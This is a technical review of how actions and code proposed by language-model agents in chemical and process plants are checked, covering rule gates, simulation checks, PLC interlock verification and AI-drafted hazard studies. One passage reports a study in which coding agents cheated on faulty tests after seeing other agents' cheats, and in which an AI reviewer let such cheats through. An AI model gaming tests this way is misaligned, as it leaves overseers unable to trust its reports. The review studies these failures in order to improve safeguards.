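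GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini found a valid route through every machine within five retries. Between 70% and 100% of their first attempts were valid, depending on the size of the machine. On the largest machines, Llama 3.2, a much smaller model, found a valid route 25% of the time at first and 30% of the time after all its retries. Although the models were instructed to avoid routes that had already failed, most retries repeated one.

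An ordinary path-finding program would solve all these puzzles almost instantly, so the test gives little evidence of whether a plant needs a language model. The puzzles were also an easy case for the check, because the list of permitted moves defined them completely and the check could not be wrong about what was allowed.

The same study compared the loop with conventional control at holding the average temperature of two small laboratory heaters at a target while a fan cooled one of them. The conventional controller did better throughout, although the abstract describes their performance as similar. On the real heaters, the average error was 1.03 degrees with GPT-3.5 and 0.76 with the conventional controller. In simulation, the errors were 0.62 and 0.21 degrees respectively.

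Timing was also a problem with the real heaters. They stayed on while the model was working, so by the time it retried, the temperatures had changed since its earlier proposal. This mismatch caused more retries, and a decision took 34 seconds on average, compared with 12 in simulation. A plant should therefore repeat the check with fresh measurements just before it carries out an action.

GPT-4o-mini repeated its mistakes in the 2026 tests of Vyas and colleagues. With the coolant valve stuck, the newer GPT-4.1-mini typically needed about two retries and recovered all ten runs. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in four runs without a retry, and failed in the other six despite its retries. If each retry had had the same 40% chance as a first attempt, the probability of failing five in a row would have been

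$$(1-0.4)^5 \approx 8\%$$

All six runs failed this way, so the model was very probably repeating one misunderstanding, which more retries would not have cured.

On the mixing unit with a degraded pump, retries succeeded in four of the nine runs that needed them. GPT-4o-mini switched on every pump and valve that the recovery required, but it also kept switching on the degraded main pump. Of its 184 activations, 71 were unnecessary. When a retry repeats a proposal that the check has already rejected, the software could save time by going straight to the fallback.

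### Rules, drawings and simulations

A rule check can use the plant's piping and instrumentation diagrams, which show every vessel, pipe, valve and sensor with its own tag. In *Safe integration of Large Language Models into industrial process control*, Schall (2026) turned such diagrams into networks that software can search. For each proposed action, the software checks that the tag exists, that the equipment can move, and that the action fits the position the equipment takes on failure. It also checks what the action would affect downstream and whether it is on a list of actions forbidden in that scenario.

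Among 43 proposals that Schall crafted, the check caught every faulty one. In 50 further runs, a language model proposed unsafe actions in 10% to 70% of cases, depending on the scenario, and the check caught all those in the categories it covered. It can miss unsafe actions outside those categories: an instruction to lower the coolant flow refers to a real valve that can move, so it passes unless someone has forbidden it. The drawing must also match the plant. Xia (2026), in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, lists the dependence on precise digital representations among the limitations of such systems, along with a continued need for people in safety-critical conditions.

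Rules can also check what an action is based on. *ADMITBench* (2026) applies its safety rules to the proposed action, because a correct diagnosis can still lead to an action that lacks evidence, exceeds the agent's authority or skips a procedure. The rules work as a series of gates, and passing one does not make up for failing another. In *OperAItor*, which uses these gates, the agent has to cite measurements from a trusted log, and its own diagnosis does not count as evidence. Vyas and Mercangöz tested the gates with 20 deliberately inadmissible proposals, and the gates blocked 12.

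A simulation shows what a proposed action would do, so it needs no list of bad actions. *OperAItor* compares both approaches with no check and with a second call to the same language model to review the proposal. The table gives the number of plant stops in 20 fault scenarios and the average time per decision. In the first column of results, the agent could decide again every five minutes while the fault lasted, whereas in the other two it could do so only when something new went wrong.

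| Check | GPT-5 nano, frequent decisions | GPT-5 nano, few decisions | Llama 3.2 3B, few decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 stops, 21 s | 7 stops, 8 s | 13 stops, 138 s |
| Same language model as reviewer | 11 stops, 29 s | 6 stops, 20 s | 15 stops, 164 s |
| Simulation | 5 stops, 167 s | 7 stops, 118 s | 12 stops, 109 s |
| Rules | 5 stops, 42 s | 5 stops, 28 s | 7 stops, 90 s |
| Rules and simulation | 6 stops, 143 s | 7 stops, 99 s | 9 stops, 191 s |

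Each combination ran only once per scenario, so a difference of one or two stops means little. The other models, Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B, had seven stops without any check and still had seven with nearly every check. Simulation helped most when GPT-5 nano could intervene often, perhaps because it then had more chances to do harm.

Surprisingly, rules alone did at least as well as rules plus simulation. One possible reason is that a stricter check rejects more proposals, and an agent whose proposal is rejected does nothing. Another is that the rules improve the proposals. Without a check, the small Llama model issued no command in the four scenarios with a single failed pump. When it had to complete the form that the rules require, it started the spare pump within 2.5 minutes. Vyas and Mercangöz point out that their experiment cannot separate the effect of better proposals from the effect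 of blocking bad actions.

Rules need no plant model, but engineers have to write them, and the agent has to produce more text to satisfy them. With few decisions, GPT-5 nano used 4.8 million tokens over the 20 scenarios with rules, 2.8 million with simulation and 0.9 million with no check. The main drawback of simulation is that it is slow, taking up 117 of the 147 minutes that the agent and its check spent on decisions. Model fees were negligible, at $1.58 for all 100 of those runs.

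A simulation can also miss problems. The one in *OperAItor* already contained the fault, but at a real plant a person or system has to diagnose the fault first, and a wrong diagnosis gives a wrong forecast. Vyas and colleagues note that a digital twin can test an action only against faults that engineers have modelled in advance. Checking actions against the rules first is sensible because it is quick, and the simulation can then test those that pass.

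### An agent on a distillation column

In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Christian Rosenthal separates the effect of the agent from that of the check. The simulated column splits a mixture of two liquids into a top product that should contain 99% of the lighter one and a bottom product that should contain 1%. The two targets are hard to hold together, because a correction to one product disturbs the other. Rosenthal ran the column in four configurations:

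- conventional single-loop (PID) control with fixed targets
- model predictive control with fixed targets
- model predictive control with an agent that sets new targets every five minutes
- the same agent and controller, with a check on each proposal

The agent uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash. To check its proposed targets, the software copies the state of the column, simulates 30 minutes with those targets and tests the result against nine constraints. These cover the purity of both products, the liquid held at the top and bottom of the column, physically possible compositions and flows, and the range of the actuators. If the forecast breaks a constraint, the software keeps the last accepted target and logs which constraint was broken and by how much. If it has not yet accepted any target, it ends the run.

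Rosenthal measured performance by the integral of the absolute error, which grows with both the size of a deviation and its duration:

$$\text{IAE} = \int |y - y_{\text{target}}|\,dt$$

The comparison between the unchecked agent and model predictive control covered 16 combinations of feed flow and feed composition. The agent's error was about a third of the controller's when the column started away from its targets and had to reach them (upper confidence bound on the ratio 0.361), but 10.18 times as large when the column was already on target and the feed changed (upper bound 16.03). Both ratios compare the 95th percentile of the errors, so they reflect bad runs more than typical ones.

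Rosenthal attributes this to the controller's reliance on a straight-line approximation of the column. An agent can help by choosing better intermediate targets when the column is far from the point where that approximation is accurate. Near that point the controller needs no help, and new targets only disturb the column.

The favourable result has weaker support than the unfavourable one. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, about 416 of the 800 runs that tested it failed, so the ratio appears to describe only the runs that finished. With a second model, Nemotron-3-Super, 767 of the 800 failed. Rosenthal did not test a nonlinear controller, which might have removed the agent's advantage. The unfavourable result held for both models, although Nemotron's error was only about 1.7 to 2 times the controller's. In a separate test at normal feed conditions, the agent worked directly above the PID loops and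 did worse than those loops alone for every disturbance.

Rosenthal recommends model predictive control for steady operation and an agent, with each action checked, for changes of operating point. This division is reasonable, but nobody has tested the two together, and the software would need a reliable way to decide when to call the agent.

### A drift whose first steps all passed

The worst failures of the unchecked agent came after a 20% rise in feed flow. At one operating point, more of the lighter liquid began to leave with the bottom product. In six of ten runs, the agent mistook the new composition for a new specification and set its target to match. As the column drifted further, the agent kept adjusting its target, and in one run the lighter liquid's share of the bottom product approached 69% instead of 1%. At another operating point, the same failure occurred at the top of the column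 in five of ten runs.

With the check in place, the first steps of this drift still passed. The check asks whether the column stays within its limits if the proposed target $r_k$ remains in force for 30 minutes from the present state $x_k$:

$$g_i\big(x(t;\,x_k,\,r_k)\big) \ge 0 \quad \text{for } 0 \le t \le 30 \text{ min and } i = 1,\dots,9$$

Here each $g_i$ is the margin to one constraint. The formula does not include the next target, $r_{k+1}$, because the agent has not written it yet. The danger came from the agent's pattern of following the column, and that pattern cannot be seen in any single proposal.

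Suppose the agent raises the impurity target for the bottom product by 0.3 percentage points at each decision, and the check blocks any action whose forecast exceeds 3%. Starting from 1%, the target reaches 2.8% after six steps, with every forecast within the limit. The check blocks the seventh step, to 3.1%, and restores the last accepted target of 2.8%, so the column keeps making a product with almost three times the permitted impurity of 1%.

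The real runs ended similarly. At the first operating point, the check reduced the median error from 6.40 to 0.486 and the 95th percentile from 11.46 to 0.774, but none of the runs that Rosenthal examined returned to specification within the simulated hour. In an earlier, smaller test, 7 of the check's 48 blocks stopped the agent from returning to specification, once because the forecast for such a large jump included a negative flow. This did not happen again in the larger test.

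Rosenthal removed the drift by adding one sentence to the agent's instructions. The original instructions were to minimise the error, but they did not make clear that the error meant the distance from the operator's specification. With this clarified, none of the 20 runs at the two operating points drifted, and the median error at the first fell to 0.126, about a quarter of the figure with the check. The clarification worked better than the check, but Rosenthal could write it only after discovering the problem, whereas the check had limited the damage without anyone having foreseen it. The clarified instructions have not been tested on other models.

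Checks of single actions also miss slow swings like those that caused the trips in Alhazmi's simulated plant. A longer forecast would help with these swings, but not with a drift in the targets themselves. To limit that drift, the agent's target must also stay within a fixed range around the operator's target. With a range of 0.5 percentage points either side, the drift in the example would stop after one step, at 1.3%. This rule takes almost no computation, but it would also block a legitimate move to a new operating point unless the operator entered the new target first.

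### A target placed exactly on a limit

In the main test, the check blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals. Of those blocks, 534 occurred because the list of constraints set the upper limit for the top product at 99%, which was also its target. Ordinary control could not hold the product at exactly 99% without sometimes exceeding it slightly.

One operating point, with a feed flow 20% below normal, shows the effect most clearly. The agent correctly proposed the specification as its first target. In the simulation, the controller overshot to 99.0483% within the first 0.1 minutes, so the margin was

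$$0.99 - 0.990483 = -0.000483$$

The check tolerates violations of only up to 0.000001, so it blocked the proposal. The check had not yet accepted an earlier target, and the run ended. All 50 runs at that operating point ended this way, several minutes before any disturbance was due. Of the four operating points tested, this was the only one where the agent had been behaving well without a check.

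Rosenthal divides the 590 blocks by their effect:

| Effect of the block | Number |
|---|---|
| Replaced a worse proposal with the specification | 318 |
| Blocked the specification, then applied it anyway | 221 |
| Ended the run, because no accepted target existed | 51 |

Some of the 318 useful blocks were partly luck, so they are weaker evidence for the check than they seem. At normal feed conditions, three of the disturbances pushed the forecast just over the purity limit whatever the agent proposed. The check then blocked 11 of 12 proposals in every run and held the specification, which left the agent with almost no control. The error was the same as without the check or lower, because the agent had been increasing it.

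The remaining run that ended early had no disturbance. The agent first proposed a poor target at a different operating point, and the check had no target to use in its place. Engineers can avoid this failure by loading a tested target before the agent makes its first proposal.

To avoid the larger problem, they can leave room for the overshoot. If the controller overshoots a target $r$ by up to $o$, the target has to satisfy

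$$r + o \le L$$

where $L$ is the limit. The largest excess in Rosenthal's runs was 0.00063, so a target of 98.93% would have peaked at about 98.99%, provided that the overshoot stayed the same. This is Rosenthal's first choice of remedy, but it does not suit a customer who has ordered at least 99%. The plant would then do better to move the limit. A product that is slightly too pure wastes some energy and is rarely dangerous, so it hardly belongs among constraints that can stop the plant. Rosenthal's other suggestions are to allow for a brief overshoot when the agent starts, and to choose a substitute target that leads back to the specification. None of these remedies has been through a test yet.

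### When the agent and the check share a model

A check is useful only if it can catch the agent's mistakes. Suppose an agent proposes raising the feed to a cooled reactor, so that the reaction gives off 100 kW of heat. The simulation used to check the proposal assumes a clean cooling jacket that removes 2.5 kW per degree of temperature difference. At a difference of 50 degrees, the simulated jacket removes 125 kW, so the proposal passes. But deposits have cut the real jacket's performance by 30%, so it removes only 87.5 kW and the reactor heats up. If the agent tested the change on the same simulation before proposing it, the test and the check were wrong for the same reason. Repeating the simulation cannot reveal this shared-model failure.

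A small chance of such a common error can outweigh everything else. If the agent proposes a harmful action with probability $p$, and the check independently misses a harmful action with probability $q$, a harmful action gets through with probability $pq$. If a common error misleads both with probability $c$, the total becomes

$$P = c + (1-c)\,pq$$

If $p$ and $q$ are both 5% and errors are independent, 0.25% of decisions would be wrong and still pass the check. A shared error in 2% of decisions raises this to about 2.2%, nine times as much. Making the check stricter against other errors would then barely lower the rate.

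Alhazmi, Rosenthal, and Vyas and Mercangöz all tested their agents' proposals on exact copies of the simulated plant, so their experiments do not measure the risk that a simulation differs from the real plant. Their results for simulation checks are therefore close to a best case. Written knowledge about a plant can also be wrong. In *OperAItor*, the agent and the rule check both rely on one database of facts about the plant, so a wrong entry could cause errors in both.

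Engineers can reduce the overlap by simulating a range of conditions. At the reactor, they could simulate each proposal with heat transfer at 60%, 80% and 100% of its clean value, and accept it only if all three forecasts are safe. Vyas and colleagues suggest similar methods, including regular recalibration against the plant.

A rule based on a direct measurement is better still, because it does not depend on the simulation. For example, the check could reject any increase in feed while the coolant valve is more than 90% open. Fouling makes the temperature loop open that valve further, so its position gives a warning even if the simulation assumes a clean jacket. The software should also compare each forecast with the plant's actual behavior, and stop accepting proposals when the two differ by more than a set amount.

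### A second language model as the checker

A language model can review the proposal without a simulation or a list of rules, but this did not work well in *OperAItor*. With a reviewer, GPT-5 nano had two more stops when it made frequent decisions and one fewer when it made few. Llama 3.2 had two more, and the other two models showed no change. Vyas and Mercangöz report that the reviewer approved some proposals that led to trips and rejected others that could have helped. In the scenario with the restricted hydrogen vent, the agent with a reviewer still emptied a drum downstream, about nine minutes later than the agent without one.

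The reviewer was the same model as the agent, so it may well have been prone to the same errors. In a separate test, two GPT-5 models kept requesting more reflux, the liquid that a drum returns to the column, while that drum was running empty, even though they had information about its level. Language models are also poor substitutes for a simulation when forecasting temperatures. In the 2025 heater study by Vyas and Mercangöz, a model's forecast was 3.3 degrees too high after 30 seconds, while the true temperature rose by only about half a degree.

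A different and stronger model might review better, but even an accurate reviewer may not stop other agents from breaking the rules. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. One of the models cheated in 7% of cases when it worked alone, but 94% of its agents cheated after they saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record.

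In another of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing in the record how another agent had cheated, and the cheat they saw was nearly always labelled "rejected".

These were programming tasks, and nobody has shown the same thing in a plant. But the same conditions exist in plants, where agents often read a log of earlier decisions and every automatic check has gaps. An agent might learn from the log that citing any recent measurement, even an irrelevant one, satisfies a rule about evidence. Models also differ in how they respond, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

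Vaid found that an explanation worked better than a bare rejection. In teams where one agent had cheated, 61 of the 80 other agents also cheated. One warning that named the faulty test and the rule cut this number to 12, and a second warning cut it to 2. But when the cheat was already marked as accepted in the record, 82% still cheated after a warning. A plant that finds a gap in its check should remove the wrongly accepted actions from the log its agents read and keep them in a separate archive for investigators.

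## Checking control code and hazard studies written by generative models

Engineers now use generative models to write code for interlocks and to draft the hazard studies that determine which interlocks a plant needs. An interlock is a rule that forces or blocks an action, such as closing the feed when cooling fails. A mistake in the code or the study may stay hidden until the fault it concerns occurs, perhaps years later, whereas a wrong setpoint usually shows in the plant's temperatures or levels within hours.

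### Code that compiles and code that works

Many interlocks run on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), rugged computers that repeat a short cycle called a scan. In each scan, the PLC reads its inputs, runs its program from top to bottom and updates its outputs. Some values carry over to the next scan, so the outputs can depend on what happened in earlier scans.

To generate a program, an engineer gives the model a written requirement and a list of inputs and outputs. The model writes the program, often in Structured Text, a standard PLC language. Engineers can then check the code in four ways:

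- A compiler finds errors of grammar and data type, which the model can try to repair.
- Tests feed the program chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones.
- A simulation of the equipment responds to the program's commands, which shows whether the job gets done.
- A model checker searches for any sequence of inputs that breaks a stated safety rule.

In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how many programs pass the first two checks. They asked eight language models to write 301 small programs from written requirements. They ran each result and a reference program on the same inputs and compared every output after every scan. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) added simulated equipment in *PLCWorld*, whose 100 tasks involve moving machine parts and handling workpieces, not chemical processes.

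| Test and model | Passes the first check | Behaves correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with reference, average of eight models | 84.9% | 74.6% |
| Comparison with reference, GPT-4o | 84.4% | 72.8% |
| Comparison with reference, GPT-5.5 | 96.7% | 84.4% |
| Simulated equipment, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.5% | about 57% |
| Simulated equipment, GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | about 62% |

In the top three rows, the first check is whether the program compiles. In the bottom two, the first check covers only the program's format and its inputs and outputs, and "correctly" means that the program finished the task without breaking a safety rule.

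One of GPT-4o's programs compiled but contained an error. It was meant to move a row of four bits one place along at each step, but it updated the first bit before copying it to the second, so the new value spread through the whole row in a single step. A later reset hid the mistake, and the final outputs were correct. A test of the final scan alone would have missed 98 of the 157 runs that finished but behaved wrongly. In a plant, an output that is wrong for two scans could clear a latched trip.

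Longer programs failed more often. When the reference program had at most 20 lines, 87% of the generated programs behaved correctly, compared with 49% when it had more than 80. A real plant's control code is usually far longer than 80 lines.

Generating several versions helps somewhat. Chen and colleagues had each model write five programs and a set of tests, then kept the program that did best on those tests. This raised the models' average from 74.6% to 83.3%, but GPT-5.5 improved only from 84.4% to 86.7%. They also reconstructed SemaPLC, a system that determines whether its own code is ready. With GPT-4o, it accepted 75 programs, six of which were wrong, and rejected 42 that were right.

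The simulated equipment exposed timing and coordination errors. In one example from Kim and colleagues, the program closes a gripper, waits for a fixed time and raises the lift. If the gripper closes slowly, the lift leaves the workpiece behind. The equivalent at the cooled reactor would be a program that starts the coolant pump, waits ten seconds and opens the feed without checking that coolant is flowing.

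In the hardest tasks, independent jobs shared equipment. GPT-5.5 completed 25% of these cases, compared with 84% of the easier ones. Its programs also broke a safety rule in 65% of the hard cases with moving machine parts and 32% of those with workpieces. Four published workflows that add planning or checking did not help consistently, although Kim and colleagues had to adapt them for the test. Newer models would probably score higher, but a program's behaviour still needs to be tested even if it compiles.

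### An interlock with one condition missing

Suppose the requirement for the cooled reactor is as follows. The feed valve must close if the temperature reaches 170 °C or the coolant flow falls below 20 m³/h. It must stay closed until the operator presses reset and conditions are normal again. A model might write:

```
IF Temp >= 170.0 OR CoolantFlow < 20.0 THEN
    Tripped := TRUE;
END_IF;
IF Reset THEN
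    Tripped := FALSE;
END_IF;
FeedOpen := OpenRequest AND NOT Tripped;
```

The program compiles and passes the obvious test. The feed closes when an engineer cuts the coolant flow, and opens again when the engineer restores the flow and presses reset. But the second condition is wrong, because it lets the reset work while the cooling is still missing.

A model checker needs a safety property to test. Here, the feed must be closed after every scan in which the reactor is too hot or has too little coolant:

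$$\mathbf{G}\,\big((\text{Temp}\ge 170 \;\vee\; \text{CoolantFlow}<20)\rightarrow \neg\,\text{FeedOpen}\big)$$

The letter $\mathbf{G}$ means "after every scan". A bounded model checker converts the program into logic and asks a solver whether a run of up to $k$ scans can break the property $P$:

$$\text{Init}(s_0)\;\wedge\;\bigwedge_{i=0}^{k-1}\text{Scan}(s_i,s_{i+1})\;\wedge\;\bigvee_{i=1}^{k}\neg P(s_i)$$

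Each $s_i$ contains all the inputs, outputs and stored values after scan $i$. If the solver finds values that make the formula true, those values are a counterexample that the engineer can replay. For this program, a single scan produces a counterexample when the temperature is 150 °C, the coolant flow is 5 m³/h, and both Reset and OpenRequest are true.

| Point in the scan | Tripped | FeedOpen |
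|---|---|---|
| Start | FALSE | FALSE |
| After the first IF | TRUE | FALSE |
| After the second IF | FALSE | FALSE |
| After the last line | FALSE | TRUE |

The program detects the loss of cooling, cancels the trip in the next IF statement and opens the feed. A reset button that sticks would therefore disable the interlock. The second condition should be:

```
IF Reset AND Temp < 165.0 AND CoolantFlow >= 20.0 THEN
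```

With this change, the property holds whatever value `Tripped` has at the start of a scan, so checking one scan from every possible starting state proves it for any number of scans. Ordinary tests could not do this, because even a single scan has four million combinations of inputs if temperature and flow can each take 1,000 values.

But the proof covers only the property as written. A program that never opens the feed would satisfy it, as would one that reopens the feed automatically as soon as the temperature drops to 169 °C. The engineer therefore needs a second property for the latch. The model checker also ignores units. If the flow meter reports litres per minute, the threshold of 20 means 1.2 m³/h instead of the intended 20 m³/h, and the interlock acts far too late. The check still passes if the property contains the same 20.

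When a model writes both the program and the properties used to check it, the same mistake can appear in both. Kim and colleagues found that this happened in Agents4PLC, one of the four workflows. The generated program waited for confirmation that a receiver held the workpiece before releasing it, but the receiver could hold it only after the release. The generated properties contained the same mistake, so the program passed its formal check and then waited forever.

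Model-checking tools are developing separately from language models. *ESBMC-PLC* (2026) applies model checking to ladder diagrams, a graphical PLC language. *A Benchmark Suite and Ground-Truth Methodology for Formal Verification of IEC 61131-3* (2026) supplies programs, properties to check them against, and evidence that lets others recheck each verdict. Engineers still have to decide which properties matter, and they mostly get them from the hazard study. If the study omits a hazard, the properties probably won't cover it.

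### How engineers look for hazards

The process industries usually identify hazards with a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which Imperial Chemical Industries developed in the 1960s. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, chemical companies adopted it widely after the Flixborough disaster, which killed 28 people. A team with different expertise divides the plant into sections called nodes and combines guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and temperature.

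In the reactor's coolant supply, a failed pump or a stuck valve might cause "less flow", which could lead to a runaway reaction. The team then lists the safeguards, such as the high-temperature trip, and decides whether the plant needs more.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts with how a plant is controlled rather than with its equipment. Analysts define the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them, then draw who or what controls each part of the plant. For every control action, they ask whether it could be dangerous if it were missing, wrong, badly timed, out of sequence, too long or too short, as *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) explains. For example, opening the reactor's feed before the coolant flows is unsafe even if every valve works. Finally, they look for what could cause each unsafe action. Analysts can also include an AI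 agent as one of the controllers.

### Language models compared with experts

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same piping and instrumentation diagram and compared the resulting worksheets with one that experts had prepared. All four models scored above 86% on similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of the models' scenarios were valid.

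A hazard worksheet can look correct and still be wrong. For example, the entry "Less coolant flow causes low reactor temperature" should say "high" instead of "low". Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet, but even at the highest validity rate, only about 13 of those would have been usable. The models also relied heavily on procedures as safeguards, such as having an operator check a valve where a trip might be needed.

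Tests of language models on System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method, had similar results. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT to analyse a car's automatic emergency braking and a system that manages electricity demand. They concluded that ChatGPT was inadequate without human help but might outperform experts if people designed the collaboration carefully. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found weaknesses in both ChatGPT and Gemini when each worked alone. Charalampidou and colleagues found that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 listed, according to Umair Siddique (2026) in *The Competence Shadow*.

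According to Fraunhofer IKS's *From "ChatGPT, list hazards" to reliable hazard identification*, simply asking a model to list hazards does not suit safety engineering, and the answers are often inconsistently structured and hard to trace.

Models may be especially likely to miss hazards that come from a combination of small deviations, such as a warm reactor with a slightly low coolant flow and a slightly high feed rate. Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, gave five models 60 sets of sensor readings. The models were almost perfect when one sensor crossed its limit, but they gave no precautionary warning when several readings were high and each was still within its limit.

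These experiments used models that are now one to three years old, so the error rates are probably out of date. Current figures are hard to get because companies rarely publish their hazard studies. Liang and Sin (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, produced about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes but had few industrial studies to compare them with. The car industry is ahead here, since *SAFARI* (2026) tests recent models on real hazard analyses from industry. At five minutes a row, a team would need about 17 hours to review the rows Liang and Sin's system produced.

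Simulation can test part of what a generative model writes. Equinor's *Automated HAZOP from STID and Simulation* describes a workflow that applies faults, such as a tripped pump or lost cooling, to a process model and records the resulting pressures and temperatures next to each row of the HAZOP worksheet. This would expose a row that wrongly lists a cold reactor as the result of lost cooling. But the workflow has a fixed list of failure types, which does not include an operator charging the wrong chemical. Equinor requires a HAZOP team to review every worksheet.

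### Invented details and wrong details

References to things that do not exist are the easiest errors to catch. If a generated shutdown procedure closes valve XV-205 and the plant has no such valve, software can find the mistake by looking up the tag in the equipment list. A real tag used in the wrong place is harder to catch. An interlock that should read the reactor temperature will pass the same lookup if it reads TT-102 instead, even if TT-102 measures the cooling jacket.

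A value in the wrong unit can also look normal, as with the flow threshold above. Engineers can store a unit with every number and let software convert it, but somebody still has to enter the right unit for each instrument.

A missing condition is harder to notice than an incorrect one because the remaining logic still makes sense. A furnace's start-up sequence might check the fuel pressure and the ignition system before opening the fuel valve, but not whether a fan has first blown any leftover gas out of the furnace. That gas could explode when the burner lights, even though every condition in the sequence is correct.

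Models also cite real standards for requirements that the standards do not contain. For example, a draft might cite IEC 61882 for a requirement that a plant test its high-temperature trip every 12 months. *Digital Twins and Artificial Intelligence for HAZOP Enhancement in Process Safety* (2026) describes IEC 61882 as guidance on how to prepare, run and record HAZOP studies. The standard does not set test intervals for trips, but the citation seems plausible because the standard concerns process safety. A reviewer should ask for the clause number and read the clause, because searching for the standard's title will only confirm that it exists.

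Schweidtmann (2026), in *ChemE-as-Code*, shows how far automatic checks can go. Agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 turned a written brief for an ammonia plant into a preliminary design, including 14 sheets of piping and instrumentation diagrams and a HAZOP, for $224 in model fees. Software with 466 rules checked the files against one another. Schweidtmann then planted errors in the finished design:

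| Planted errors | Identified |
|---|---|
| Written with knowledge of the rules | 19 of 19 |
| Written without seeing the rules | 4 of 12 |
| Implausible values that did not conflict with other files | 0 of 4 |

The second row is a better guide to unexpected mistakes, although it covers only 12 errors, which another AI session wrote. The rules caught a mistyped relief-valve tag and a trip that shared its sensor with the control loop it was supposed to back up. They did not identify a relief valve set above its vessel's design pressure, which could let the vessel burst before the valve opened; the software reported only that something in the file had changed. It reported nothing when a let-down valve, which separates high pressure from low, was changed to open on failure instead of closing.

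Schweidtmann also asked an agent to raise the plant's capacity by 20%. The agent updated 128 files, and the checks found no errors. But it had not enlarged any pipes, and it estimated that 36 lines would carry fluid faster than their design allowed. The agent reported this, but an engineer who looked only at the error count would have missed it.

### What is missing from the page

A missing row in a HAZOP is harder for a reviewer to catch than a wrong one, because there is no entry to question. The same problem affects studies generated from a database. In *Automating Cause–Effect Specification with Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models* (Vyas, Gill and Mercangöz, 2026), software drew up a table of faults and responses from a database, and GPT-4o-mini turned each row into an explanation and a formal rule. The model was instructed not to invent equipment or thresholds, and it invented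 none. The table covered all eight faults in the database, but that 100% coverage would not reveal a fault that engineers had forgotten to include in the database.

Code reconstructed from plant records, the subject of *Trace2ST* (2026), has a similar weakness. If the plant never lost cooling during the recording, the records do not show how the old controller would have responded, and the new program may lack that response.

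One remedy is to have ordinary software create the empty table. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) does this for STPA by combining every component with every possible unsafe action. For a HAZOP of the reactor, five quantities and five guide words would give 25 cells per node. Some combinations make no sense, but the model would have to mark those, and a reviewer would see any cell it left blank. This does not help if the drawing lacks a pipe or the model lists only one of three causes in a cell.

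### Whether an engineer's review is enough

The usual remedy for all these errors is review by a qualified engineer, but not every design system includes it. Of the eight systems reviewed in *Multi-agent systems for chemical engineering* (Rupprecht, Gao and colleagues, 2025), only two had a built-in role for a person, and both of those drew process diagrams.

In Schweidtmann's project, AI reviewers noticed that the design did not account for a tube bursting inside certain heat exchangers with a large pressure difference between their two sides. An experienced engineer would probably have noticed this too. But the reviewers used the same model as the designers, and no independent engineer has checked the design, so nobody knows how many hazards they missed.

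Umair Siddique argues that reading an AI-drafted hazard study first makes engineers worse at finding what the draft lacks. The draft influences which kinds of failure they think matter, and checking its entries takes time they could spend looking for other hazards. An engineer who thinks of an extra hazard may also doubt it because it is not in the draft, and managers may shorten the study because the draft took only minutes. Siddique estimates that reviewers spend 60–70% of their effort checking the existing entries, but this figure was not measured. The argument as a whole is a theory based on research into automation bias.

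A small calculation shows why the order of work could matter. Suppose the engineer alone would find a share $h$ of the hazards and the model finds a share $a$. If the engineer reads the draft first and finds a share $r$ of the hazards missing from it, the final study contains

$$Q = a + (1-a)\,r$$

With $h$ = 80% and $a$ = 60%, the review beats the engineer working alone only if $r$ is above 50%. If the draft distracts the engineer so much that $r$ falls to 40%, the study contains 76% of the hazards, which is worse than having no AI. If both work independently and then combine their lists, and their misses are unrelated, the result is

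$$1-(1-0.8)(1-0.6) = 92\%$$

The best evidence that $r$ can fall comes from outside engineering. Dell'Acqua and colleagues, whom Siddique cites, tested 758 consultants and found that AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's ability. No published experiment seems to have removed known hazards from an AI-written HAZOP and counted how many engineers noticed. A company could run such an experiment cheaply with one of its own old studies, and should do so before relying on review alone.

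Until then, the safer order for a hazardous unit is for the team to make its own list before it sees the AI's. This gives up much of the time saving, so a company might reserve it for the nodes where a missed hazard could kill someone. It also gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. If the team finds 40 hazards, the model finds 30 valid ones and 24 are on both lists, the estimated total is

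$$\frac{40\times 30}{24} = 50$$

The two lists together contain 46 different hazards, so an estimated four are still missing. The true number missing is likely to be higher, because hazards that are hard for the model to find are often hard for people to find too.

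## Keeping the safety system independent and recalculating the risk

Most plants finished their hazard study before anyone proposed an agent, so the study leaves out upsets the agent might cause. It probably also assumes that the operator, the trip and the relief valve will not all fail for the same reason. An agent can make that assumption false without touching the safety system, for instance by showing the operator a wrong temperature.

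### What independence requires

The process industries follow IEC 61511, a standard for safety instrumented systems. IEC's *Functional safety* (2026) dates the current edition to 2016, with an amendment in 2017. The first edition (IEC, 2003) already required plants to keep the ordinary control system, where an AI agent belongs, separate from the safety system, unless the control system itself meets the standard.

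At the cooled reactor, the high-temperature trip therefore needs its own sensor, logic and valve. If the trip shared a sensor with the temperature loop and that sensor stuck at 160 °C, below the 165 °C setpoint, the loop would keep closing the coolant valve. The trip would receive the same reading and never act, so one broken sensor would both cause the emergency and disable the protection. The 2016 edition allows such sharing only if an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable, according to extracts in Scribd's *BPCS Requirements*.

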